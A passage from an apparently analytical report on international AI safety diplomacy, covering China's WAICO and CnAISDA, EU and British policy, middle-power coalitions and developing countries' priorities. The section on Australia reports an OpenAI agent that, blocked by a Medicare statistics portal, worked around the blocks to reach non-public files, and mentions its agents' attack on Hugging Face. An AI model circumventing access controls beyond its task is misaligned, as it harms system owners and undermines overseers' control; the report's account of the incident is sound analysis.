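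The framework is the clearest evidence that a Chinese state body uses "loss of control" in roughly the same sense as Bengio and his colleagues. But it comes from a standards committee, and Xi's own words remain general enough to support either technical safety research or tighter political supervision of companies. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, links the leadership's greater attention to safety to the progress of Chinese models.

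### WAICO, from proposal to organisation

Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes the plan as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. Xi promoted it that autumn at the APEC summit in South Korea. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of that meeting. In June 2026 the Chinese government said it was stepping up preparations for the organisation, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

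Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent, Shanghai-based intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed that day, and SESEC counted 37 members by early August.

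Under the agreement, a Council of members takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit non-member states and international organisations as observers and can set up working groups. SESEC reports three priorities for WAICO's work:

- building members' capacity through training, policy exchanges, technical cooperation and joint research;
- matching the supply of AI technology with demand for it, and encouraging countries to build open-source projects together;
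- supporting the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, gives a more technical list that includes harmonising standards and making different countries' AI systems work together. Neither list includes testing frontier models or setting limits on them, so WAICO is a safety body only in a loose sense, even though its aims mention safe and trustworthy AI.

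WAICO's relationship to the UN is more complicated than China's description suggests. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and the organisation promises to help the UN play a better role. But it operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global observes, so the General Assembly does not supervise it. In 2023 China supported UN discussions about creating an international institution, but it then created one through a separate agreement among willing states. A Chinese official could reasonably answer that the UN Global Dialogue is too small to run training programmes. WAICO could run them, but its base in Shanghai also gives China a permanent source of influence.

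Xi announced China's main pledges in his speech the next day. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for people from developing countries. It will build centres for applying AI with six regional groupings: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It will also help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system.

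The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than ten per country if spread evenly across more than a hundred developing countries. That is enough to help a ministry but not to create a national workforce. The weather system may do more good, because a warning reaches everyone in the path of a storm. None of the three pledges included a sum of money or computing power. According to Caixin Global, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in his conference speech for developing countries to have wider access to advanced models and compute.

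Xi also made these promises on behalf of China rather than WAICO, so China could fulfil all of them through its embassies and existing programmes even if WAICO did very little.

### Whether WAICO spreads the Chinese AI stack

In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a way to move the Global South onto China's AI stack. She argues that many developing countries cannot afford the leading American models and do not want to follow rules from institutions they did not help build, so a body in Shanghai may appeal to them. She thinks the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

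Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, puts more weight on diplomacy. She thinks Beijing is openly recruiting friends outside the West and that its offer of protection against exclusion will appeal to most countries, since few have a frontier laboratory. Tanner and colleagues likewise think Beijing wants to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance, a goal that has more to do with rules and membership than with products.

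China replies that it is defending other countries' freedom to choose. At the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products without being "coerced into taking sides" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). Kratsios had told the Delhi summit that sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology. Each country's definition suits its own exports. The American one gives states a reason to buy the strongest models, while the Chinese one gives them a reason to resist American pressure against buying from China.

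The official tasks support part of Schaefer's interpretation. WAICO is meant to match suppliers of AI with buyers, and its host, China, is the largest supplier among its members, so it will probably help Chinese companies find customers. Common technical standards based on Chinese practice would help them too. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape the rules together or in effect adopt Chinese ones, and notes that most have limited technical capabilities. Membership does not oblige anyone to buy Chinese technology, however. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining the American-led Pax Silica.

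There is little evidence that WAICO has delivered anything. In early August 2026 it was still settling its leadership. Little is known about its funding or specific projects, according to Veronika Blablová's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia. She calls WAICO a container for activities that China already carries out with individual countries, and expects standards to spread with Chinese infrastructure and models rather than through WAICO documents. If she is right, Chinese technology would spread at much the same speed without WAICO, and the organisation's main value to Beijing would be a standing group of supporters for China's positions at the UN.

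In another CEIAS contribution, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, fears that WAICO could make state control of information seem normal, even if no member bought Chinese chips. He argues that an institution gains influence by training officials, setting technical standards and bringing governments together. Costigan similarly questions Xi's promise to respect other cultures. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's development of its own language model that uses traditional characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities.

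The commercial motive also has limits. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, and the economist Alicia García Herrero notes in the same collection that this leaves the companies little power to charge for them. China may gain customers for data centres and services, but it is more likely to gain influence. The claim that WAICO spreads the Chinese stack is a sensible forecast, but no completed project supports it yet. The best test will be whether the matching service accepts suppliers from other countries and whose standards the working groups adopt.

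### Suspicions about American proposals

A May 2026 Geopolitechs essay reports several reasons why Chinese experts distrust American offers to cooperate on AI safety. It does not name these experts, so it shows which arguments circulate in Chinese policy discussions but not how many people accept them.

The broadest suspicion is that safety talks would constrain a rising rival. Some Chinese observers think Washington seeks negotiated limits when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when the lead is large. The timing gives this view some support, since American interest in talks revived as estimates put the leading Chinese models only months behind. Many analysts also say they cannot trust an offer of mutual security from a government tightening its hardware controls. But a limit on both countries would also slow the Americans, and a common cap on capability would narrow their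 lead. An agreement would hold China back mainly if it left the chip controls in place and required Chinese companies to slow down or reveal more than American ones.

Some Chinese experts also fear that American testers would use joint safety evaluations to collect intelligence on Chinese companies and perhaps on sensitive government data. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them, but a thorough check of a frontier model may require access to its training data, its code and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. According to Geopolitechs, such deep inspection would probably be unacceptable to China, while promises based only on a model's outward behaviour are hard to verify. American specialists have proposed that the two sides share testing methods and standards but not their models. That would reduce the risk of spying, but neither side could be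 sure that the other was applying the methods honestly.

Chinese observers also doubt that an American president can bind his successors. Congress or a later administration could abandon an agreement after China had made concessions, and could even cite the arrangements as proof that China was hiding something. Trump gave them reason for this doubt when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, as Singer and colleagues note. The objection is strongest against commitments that would require China to give up a lot, such as a limit on training, and weaker against a channel for reporting accidents, because China would lose little if the Americans stopped using it.

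The last concern is China's standing with developing countries. Beijing asks them to support governance through the UN, where every state has a voice. If Beijing moved quickly to a two-power arrangement with the United States, or "G2", it would be harder for China to present itself as their representative.

Chinese suspicion also stems partly from resentment. Geopolitechs describes Chinese experts who ask why the United States leads the discussion of AI safety when it has no basic federal law on AI, while China has rules for filing models and controlling their content. Americans in these exchanges reply that California has its own law on frontier models and that consumer-protection rules already apply to AI. They also say that most current laws in either country do not address systems that deceive people or act beyond their instructions. The two sides are partly talking about different things,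 since many Chinese officials and companies still mean content, copyright and chip restrictions when they discuss AI safety.

### What Chinese experts want from talks

Four Chinese publications on the subject appeared between 11 and 14 May 2026, around Trump's visit to Beijing. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from AI Safety in China, summarises all four and notes that they do not represent government policy. The table below also draws on Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026).

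| Author | What talks should cover | Who should take part | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai Cuihong, Fudan University | Cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure, nuclear command | China and the United States, with the Global South included in wider governance | Exchange in both directions; no rules written by Washington alone |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Cyber and biological risks, methods of safety testing, reports of AI incidents | China and the United States | Washington stops treating all AI governance as containment |
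| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua University | Nuclear command first; also AI agents, terrorism, jobs, climate and health | China and the United States, then other nuclear powers and the UN | Red lines that both sides accept |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank | Loss of control and its effects on nuclear, biological, financial and social security | China and the United States lead other countries | Stable relations between the two |

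All four want talks, but they disagree about who should lead. The CICIR essay argues that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring the world to an effective framework. Cai says that AI governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers. Her position fits Xi's speech and WAICO, while CICIR's is close to the G2 that other Chinese analysts fear. Sun tries to connect the two approaches. He would add detailed procedures to the 2024 Biden-Xi understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, then extend it to Britain, France and Russia and bring it to the UN. His plan assumes that the understanding has survived the change of US president, which the more distrustful analysts would not take for granted.

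They also differ on how much to attempt. Xiao calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers small technical steps, such as parallel exercises by the two countries and agreed definitions. One of her reasons is that a government whose networks fail because of a malfunctioning AI system may wrongly think its rival has attacked it, and a working channel could prevent retaliation. Sun's agenda is much longer and includes employment and public health. A long agenda lets both governments announce progress on easy subjects, but it can also draw attention away from the dangerous ones.

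Cai gives the most precise account of what China would refuse. She supports exchanges on testing methods, safety incidents and deepfake detection, provided they are mutual. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into American schemes for assessing risk or checking compliance. She also opposes using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or the movement of scientists. Her objections put Xi's phrase about overstretching into practical terms and would rule out much of current American policy.

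Xiao directs more of her criticism at American attitudes. She writes that talk of winning an AI race makes cooperation politically difficult when it is most needed, and that officials in Washington increasingly present export controls and technology alliances as matters of national security. She does not apply the same criticism to Beijing, although Chinese policy also seeks technological self-sufficiency. She bases her claim that experts on both sides have similar fears on her own experience of unofficial meetings. Those meetings attract people who already take the risks seriously, and the officials who would have to act on these fears may not share them.

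### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Chinese scientists and policy advisers began to seek a national counterpart to the British and American safety institutes after the Bletchley summit. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete for the role, and some set up websites on which they claimed to represent a Chinese institute. This led to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025.

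CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry, according to Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews. Some members test models for dangers such as helping users make chemical weapons. CnAISDA itself did not, and in June 2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. Canada, France and India also chose networks, but China's focuses on catastrophic risk, unlike the French and Indian ones.

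The network's main job is to represent China abroad. Its website was available only in English when Singer and colleagues examined it. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Its leading figures are well known outside China. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told the 2024 Shanghai conference that humans would be eliminated if they did nothing about more powerful machines. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is not listed on the website but announced the network in Paris and in a newspaper article.

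Fu said that CnAISDA had government support. Singer and colleagues find the claim credible but could not establish which part of the government provided the support. This ambiguity is useful to Beijing because its experts can discuss extinction or red lines with foreign scientists without committing the state, and leaders can adopt the ideas later or ignore them. Because CnAISDA is a network, the government also does not have to choose one organisation over its rivals. Foreign partners get access to people who advise Chinese leaders, but they cannot assume that an agreement with those people will lead to a rule for Chinese companies.

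Officials speak for China on other parts of AI diplomacy. The foreign ministry handles relations with the UN and signed the WAICO agreement, and the country's planning commission issued an action plan for AI cooperation at the 2026 Shanghai conference. Members of CnAISDA also sometimes act under their own names. In July 2026, for example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative in Geneva to pool methods for evaluating models, as Tanner and colleagues report. A foreign government asking for China's view on AI safety may therefore hear different priorities from diplomats, planners and scientists.

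The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris goes further than most official statements. It would make the UN the central forum for consultation and give the safety institutes an active role in sharing good practice. It also says the international community should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The English text, which Singer and colleagues reproduce beside the Chinese, is slightly firmer than the original Chinese. It proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text asks only for warnings about such systems.

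The call to curb dangerous models is difficult to reconcile with Chinese support for open-source AI, because an open model cannot be recalled once it is released. In her article, Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find faults. She explicitly disagreed with Bengio, who has warned that releasing ever more powerful open models could lead to catastrophe. Her argument works for faults that users can find and repair, but it does little to address the risk that a model gives good instructions for making a weapon.

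Singer and colleagues conclude that the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, although the scientists who built it appear sincerely worried. American partners were hard to find in 2025. The Commerce Department had placed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its list of restricted foreign organisations, and Congress was considering limits on joint AI research with China. Other governments were freer to work with Chinese organisations. The British institute had already approached some, and Singapore had worked with the Beijing academy on adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a model behave dangerously.

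## The European Union, Britain and other American allies

Many American allies want common rules for advanced AI, but they buy the technology from the United States and often rely on American military protection. The United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13, according to *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

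These allies fear the dangers of models that they did not build and often cannot inspect. Strict rules of their own could anger Washington or lead developers to keep their best models out of the country, but if they simply accept American terms, they will live under rules that others wrote. The EU has tried to avoid this through legislation and Britain through expertise. Since 2025 a growning number of governments have also tried to gain influence by working together. They call themselves middle powers, meaning states with economic and diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China on their own.

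### The EU's case in Geneva

Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, spoke for the EU at the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026. In his speech, published by the EU as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he asked for "a credible, independent scientific baseline". He said this would help countries avoid a race to the bottom in which they pursue technological advances regardless of the consequences.

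Viola said the political debate was outpacing the evidence, and that governments were acting, or failing to act, based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. A government that fears falling behind can easily dismiss a warning as speculation if no trusted body has checked it. The EU wants the UN's scientific panel to check such warnings, and Viola said it was critical that the panel work free of outside pressure.

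Agreement on the facts would not end a race by itself. Two governments can both believe a model is dangerous and still build it because each expects the other to. The European proposal is more useful where governments disagree about whether a risk exists. Kratsios, for example, calls existential risk an ideological fixation.

Viola based the European approach on international human rights law. He spoke longest about children, whom AI can manipulate and exploit. He also mentioned attacks on power grids, AI's use of energy and water, and artists and journalists who are paid too little for the work that AI systems learn from. He did not mention loss of control. He argued that safeguards help growth because people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. Kratsios had made much the same point about trust, but he wants each country to design its own safeguards.

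The EU is also trying to depend less on others. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026), an account by the bloc's diplomatic service, describes investments in European supercomputing sites called "AI Factories" and "AI Gigafactories", as well as plans for sovereign AI infrastructure.

Viola set a low bar for the Geneva meeting. It would succeed if it clarified the opportunities and challenges and if governments showed they were willing to continue. Less than three months later, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed a call for governments to explore an international institution on frontier AI, which was a much larger request.

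### The Brussels effect and the Digital Omnibus

European officials expected the AI Act, adopted in 2024, to influence countries that had no part in writing it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the Brussels effect. It works in four steps:

1. The EU is a large and wealthy market, so companies rarely want to leave it.
2. The Act applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based.
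3. If a separate European version would cost more than following European rules everywhere, the company follows them everywhere.
4. A company that has already paid to comply has a reason to support similar laws elsewhere, because its rivals would then have to pay too. Foreign legislators also have a finished text to copy.

The Brussels effect, in which companies extend European rules to the rest of the world, should be stronger for frontier models than for many of the high-risk uses that the Act regulates. A developer trains a frontier model once, so duties on training or testing affect the version that everyone uses. A tool for screening job applicants is easier to adapt, since its maker can add human review for European customers alone.

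The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays the rules on high-risk uses. It moves the start of duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission argued that companies needed technical standards that were not yet ready.

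During the delay, companies have no binding European rules on high-risk uses that they could apply in other markets too, and foreign legislators cannot see how those rules work in practice. Other countries also have time to set their own example. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, well before the EU's main high-risk duties. Companies may also conclude that lobbying works and wait for another delay instead of preparing.

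The Omnibus does less damage to European influence over frontier models. The Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act closest to AI safety diplomacy, began in August 2025. For the most capable models, they include assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

American officials say that European digital rules single out American companies and amount to protectionism. The US Embassy similarly warned that a British ban would burden American firms, according to *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House. The warning echoed an order by Trump against the "overseas extortion" of US technology companies.

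European officials reply that the rules depend on risk, not on a company's nationality. Viola said in Geneva that the EU applies uniform rules across its single market and intervenes only where a risk is too high or unacceptable. Mistral, the leading French developer, has to obey the same law as OpenAI. The American complaint still has some basis, since most leading developers outside China are American, so rules on frontier models fall mostly on them. European governments are also funding local competitors. But an unequal burden does not prove a protectionist motive, and if the EU mainly wanted to hurt American companies, it would have had little reason to delay the high-risk rules for them too. The Commission has also signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration.

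### Britain's summit and its testing institute

Britain has excellent AI researchers but no leading laboratory under British ownership. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. In 2023 Sunak thought Britain could still lead in safety, and said he wanted the country to be the home of global AI safety regulation. A summit let Britain help set the agenda without paying to build frontier models.

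Sunak invited China although members of his party objected. He argued that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the first plenary session. Britain, the United States and China agreed on the "need for international action", according to The Star's *UK, US, China sign AI safety pledge at UK summit* (2023). The UK government also listed Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia among the countries that endorsed the declaration, which recognised risks from deliberate misuse and from unintended problems of control.

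China did not take part in the whole summit. Cuéllar names the American vice president, the Commission's president, the Italian prime minister and company heads among those at the closed final session, but no Chinese official. They discussed, among other things, how best to engage countries such as China. Cuéllar calls the summit a major diplomatic achievement, though he was hardly neutral, since his institution had helped Britain prepare it.

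The testing institute announced at Bletchley has probably served British interests longer than the declaration. Because it tests frontier models, ministers can learn of a new danger without relying on the developer's word or on American intelligence. Its staff also have skills that other governments want. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She noted foreign interest in the institute, and added that the cooperation should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, home to five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

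Some British analysts want to use Britain's AI safety expertise as a bargaining tool. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that both Washington and the leading laboratories should have commercial and strategic reasons to keep Britain supplied with AI, and that safety expertise is one of the assets that could provide them. An article from the Carnegie Endowment makes a similar case for specialised AI infrastructure companies such as Fractile and OLIX. Public money has helped some such companies grow.

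The weakness of this strategy is that the institute needs developers' agreement to test their models. If a company withheld a new model, or the American government told it to, Britain would lose much of what makes the institute valuable. The institute therefore gives Britain some influence but also a reason to stay on good terms with American companies and officials.

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 surprised many observers because Britain had started the series of summits. A government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder national security questions, as HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea signed, as did China, according to a list published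 by the Prime Minister of Canada.

Britain's stated reason is plausible, since the Paris text put far less weight on severe risks than the Bletchley declaration did. But the refusal also aligned Britain with the United States on the day that Vance attacked excessive regulation. Ministers may also have refused partly to please the Trump administration, but the public record does not show whether they did.

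Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, though much of this work had begun under the old name. The change separated the institute from disputes about bias and free speech, which the Trump administration associates with the word "safety". It also made the institute easier to defend to ministers who worry more about hostile states than about rogue AI.

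In 2025 Britain also agreed a large computing deal with the chip designer Nvidia and a technology pact with Washington. *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (Turobov, 2025), a post from a Cambridge policy school, warned that such agreements could make the country too dependent on American firms. By July 2026 Chatham House thought that a strategy based only on closeness to the United States looked "less sensible with every passing day". The European Council on Foreign Relations adds that Washington had already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

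The British government has since moved a little closer to the other middle powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would take a lead in seeking a global agreement on AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that ministers are considering a law to make companies report serious AI incidents, and that AI will be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

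### Japan, South Korea and Canada

Japan wants its companies and public services to adopt AI without heavy regulation. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it promised to support adoption while monitoring the risks, according to ThePrint. The Hiroshima process, which Japan began that year, suited this aim. It produced guiding principles and a code of conduct that ask developers to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate" risks throughout a system's life. *G7 warns of AI self replication risk*, in the Australian computing society's magazine Information Age, notes that most of the language is broad, although the texts also name specific dangers such as help with biological weapons. The code is voluntary, so a Japanese company can follow it without waiting for a new law, and doing so may help it satisfy foreign customers.

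South Korea has companies that can benefit from its role in AI safety talks. Naver develops its own AI models and Samsung makes memory chips for AI servers. Both were among the sixteen companies that made safety pledges at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration there, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024). China did not sign the leaders' declaration. By hosting the summit, South Korea helped write standards that its own companies would later have to meet.

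Canada mainly wants to depend less on American technology companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), a conversation with David Lametti, the country's ambassador to the UN, explains that Canada has given up on a comprehensive AI law. It prefers to build its own AI capacity, pass laws on particular problems and join a different coalition for each issue. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney called on middle powers to work together, and in October he made an announcement on digital sovereignty at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

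### Australia and the OpenAI agent

Australia has no frontier developer, but in June 2026 an AI agent run by an American one, OpenAI, breached an Australian government web portal. OpenAI had set the agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the blocks and reached both public and non-public files.

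The direct harm was small. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Its agents may also have visited three other official websites, but ministers said those visits appeared normal. Still, the agent kept going after the portal refused it, a mild real-world example of what researchers call loss of control.

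OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, about three months after the breach. The company found the activity during a review that followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company later admitted its first responses "fell short". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the government as well.

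The government began with its own defences. It set up a taskforce, opened a forensic investigation and ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 10 November it announced plans to regulate the developers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists three failures for which a new AI safety regulator could impose significant penalties:

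- breaching mandatory safety and security duties;
- refusing independent checks of a model;
- failing to report a cybersecurity incident rapidly.

Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent checks. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is that officials consider changes to criminal law, including a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company could commit this offence if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that the company intended the harm, which matters because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agent to break in.

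None of this was in force in November. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that under the recommendations, officials should consider reporting deadlines, but there is no rule or starting date. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models. Enforcement could also be difficult because the developers' offices, staff and most advanced systems are largely abroad. Australia could fine a company that does business there, but it would probably need American help to investigate a laboratory in California.

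### Cooperation among middle powers

Albanese also endorsed the most ambitious joint statement so far, which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026 with the support of leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

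The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were missing at the launch. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed, although both had endorsed Washington's June statement against strict regulation. They may see no conflict between the two texts, or they may have backed both because neither required them to do anything.

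Smaller projects have followed. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Ministers also adopted a statement on the region's reliance on a few providers of critical digital services. Britain and Norway promised to explore shared computing infrastructure, defence projects and cooperation between their AI testing bodies in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November.

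The economic case for cooperation is that middle powers could share costs that none can meet alone. The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes a club of the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Its members would fund joint research and look for approaches to AI that need less money than the American one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but that together they can keep a real choice of technology. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the more modest proposal that Britain and Canada help each other put AI into practical use, where both have struggled.

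A coalition could also put pressure on developers. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, one speaker said that many people at the leading American companies were very concerned about how fast AI was developing and wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports the remark without naming the speaker, so it is weak evidence of what those employees think. Another speaker said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada did not have the chips to make the demand matter, and saw this as a reason to build a coalition. But countries that each lack enough chips might still not have enough when they act together.

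Leicht (2026) takes this objection further in *The Moonshot*, written after Washington cut off foreign access to Fable 5. He argues that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI. If frontier models prove decisive for economic and military power, he thinks, a country that wants real sovereignty must compete to build them, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". Yet he also says that middle powers are not set up to do this, and that secure access to American models remains their best hope. The European Council on Foreign Relations accepts that catching up would probably be too expensive for any single middle power.

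Lack of compute matters less if the aim is to regulate models rather than build them. A government can require incident reports or fine a company that hides a breach without owning a supercomputer, and a group of rich countries could threaten to close a large market. But these countries also want the models, so a developer that expects them to give in can ignore the threat, and each government has a reason to seek its own arrangement with Washington. Carney urged middle powers to stand together in January, but at the G7 summit in June he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI.

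## India and the developing countries

The UN received more than 1,500 submissions before its Geneva meeting of July 2026. ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Respondents could pick up to four urgent themes from a list, as the OECD's completed form (2026) shows, so the ranking probably reflects how often each group picked a theme. A government could pick both capacity-building and safety.

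Many of the people who put safety first probably live in developing countries. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, write that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more of them than any other group. The disagreement therefore seems to be largely between governments and other groups within the same countries, rather than between poor countries and rich ones. The published result combines all governments' answers, so it does not show whether Germany and Malawi answered similarly.

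### Why governments put capacity first

For the Global South, AI is "first and foremost a development issue", according to the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The centre, a research and policy body set up by developing countries, warns that these countries risk depending on foreign AI systems, some trained on the countries' own data.

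Some governments see exclusion from AI as a more immediate danger than loss of control. An AI system might or might not escape human control in the future, but a clinic without reliable electricity or an internet connection cannot use AI today. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an unofficial automatic transcript of speeches given in Geneva on 7 July, contains many versions of this argument. Uganda's minister said that Africa had less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that 27% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, against 15% in the Global South, and that on current trends the northern rate would be more than double the southern one within a year. Microsoft gains from wider use because it sells AI services, but the ministers who spoke that afternoon described the same gap.

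Developing countries have also had little part in writing the rules. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, found that seven countries belonged to every one of a sample of international efforts to govern AI, while 118, mainly in the Global South, belonged to none.

These governments also argue that early rules could make the present order permanent. Malawi's information minister said in Geneva, "We lack the scale, yet we are expected to meet the same high standards." He said his country had to accept unacceptable risks or be left behind. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, summarized her government's position as "capacity before compliance".

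Suppose an international standard required safety tests and detailed documentation for any AI system used in hospitals. A large American company could spread the cost over customers in dozens of countries. A start-up in Malawi would have to pay a foreign laboratory to do the tests, and might give up. If it did, local hospitals would buy the American system, and Malawi would have fewer people able to build future systems.

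Kratsios had used a similar argument in Delhi to reject global governance of AI, but most of the ministers in Geneva wanted to take part in writing common rules and to get help meeting them.

The lock-in argument is much stronger for rules on everyday uses of AI than for rules on frontier models. Requiring American and Chinese developers to test a model before release would not directly burden a company in Malawi, and might protect its customers. Developing countries could still lose if testing delayed a release or raised prices, or if a developer decided a small market was not worth the paperwork.

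These governments also want money. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, says talks on AI governance must come with adequate financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, particularly from developed countries. Technology transfer means passing on the equipment and know-how to make or run a technology, on easier terms than the market offers. Pakistan's minister told the Geneva meeting that "inclusion without investment is an empty promise". She and her Zimbabwean colleague backed the UN Secretary-General's proposal for a Global Fund for AI. Senegal's minister said the proposal also includes a platform for coordinating donors and a way to contribute in kind, possibly with computing time or teaching.

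A fund would help only if it paid for the right things. A UNESCO official told the same meeting that 66 UN bodies were running 623 AI initiatives, and that only 87 involved more than one body. Tools and research products were the most common, with about 500 of each, while training and reports on results together came to 152. These figures suggest that the UN system already produces plenty of guidance, but that trained people and evidence that the help works are scarce.

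### Objections from the same countries

The most serious objection to putting capacity first is that poorer states may suffer more from AI-enabled harm and be less able to respond. A fraud campaign that a large European bank would detect may succeed against a bank without a security team. A government that spends several years on adoption before turning to safety will spend them adding systems it cannot check.

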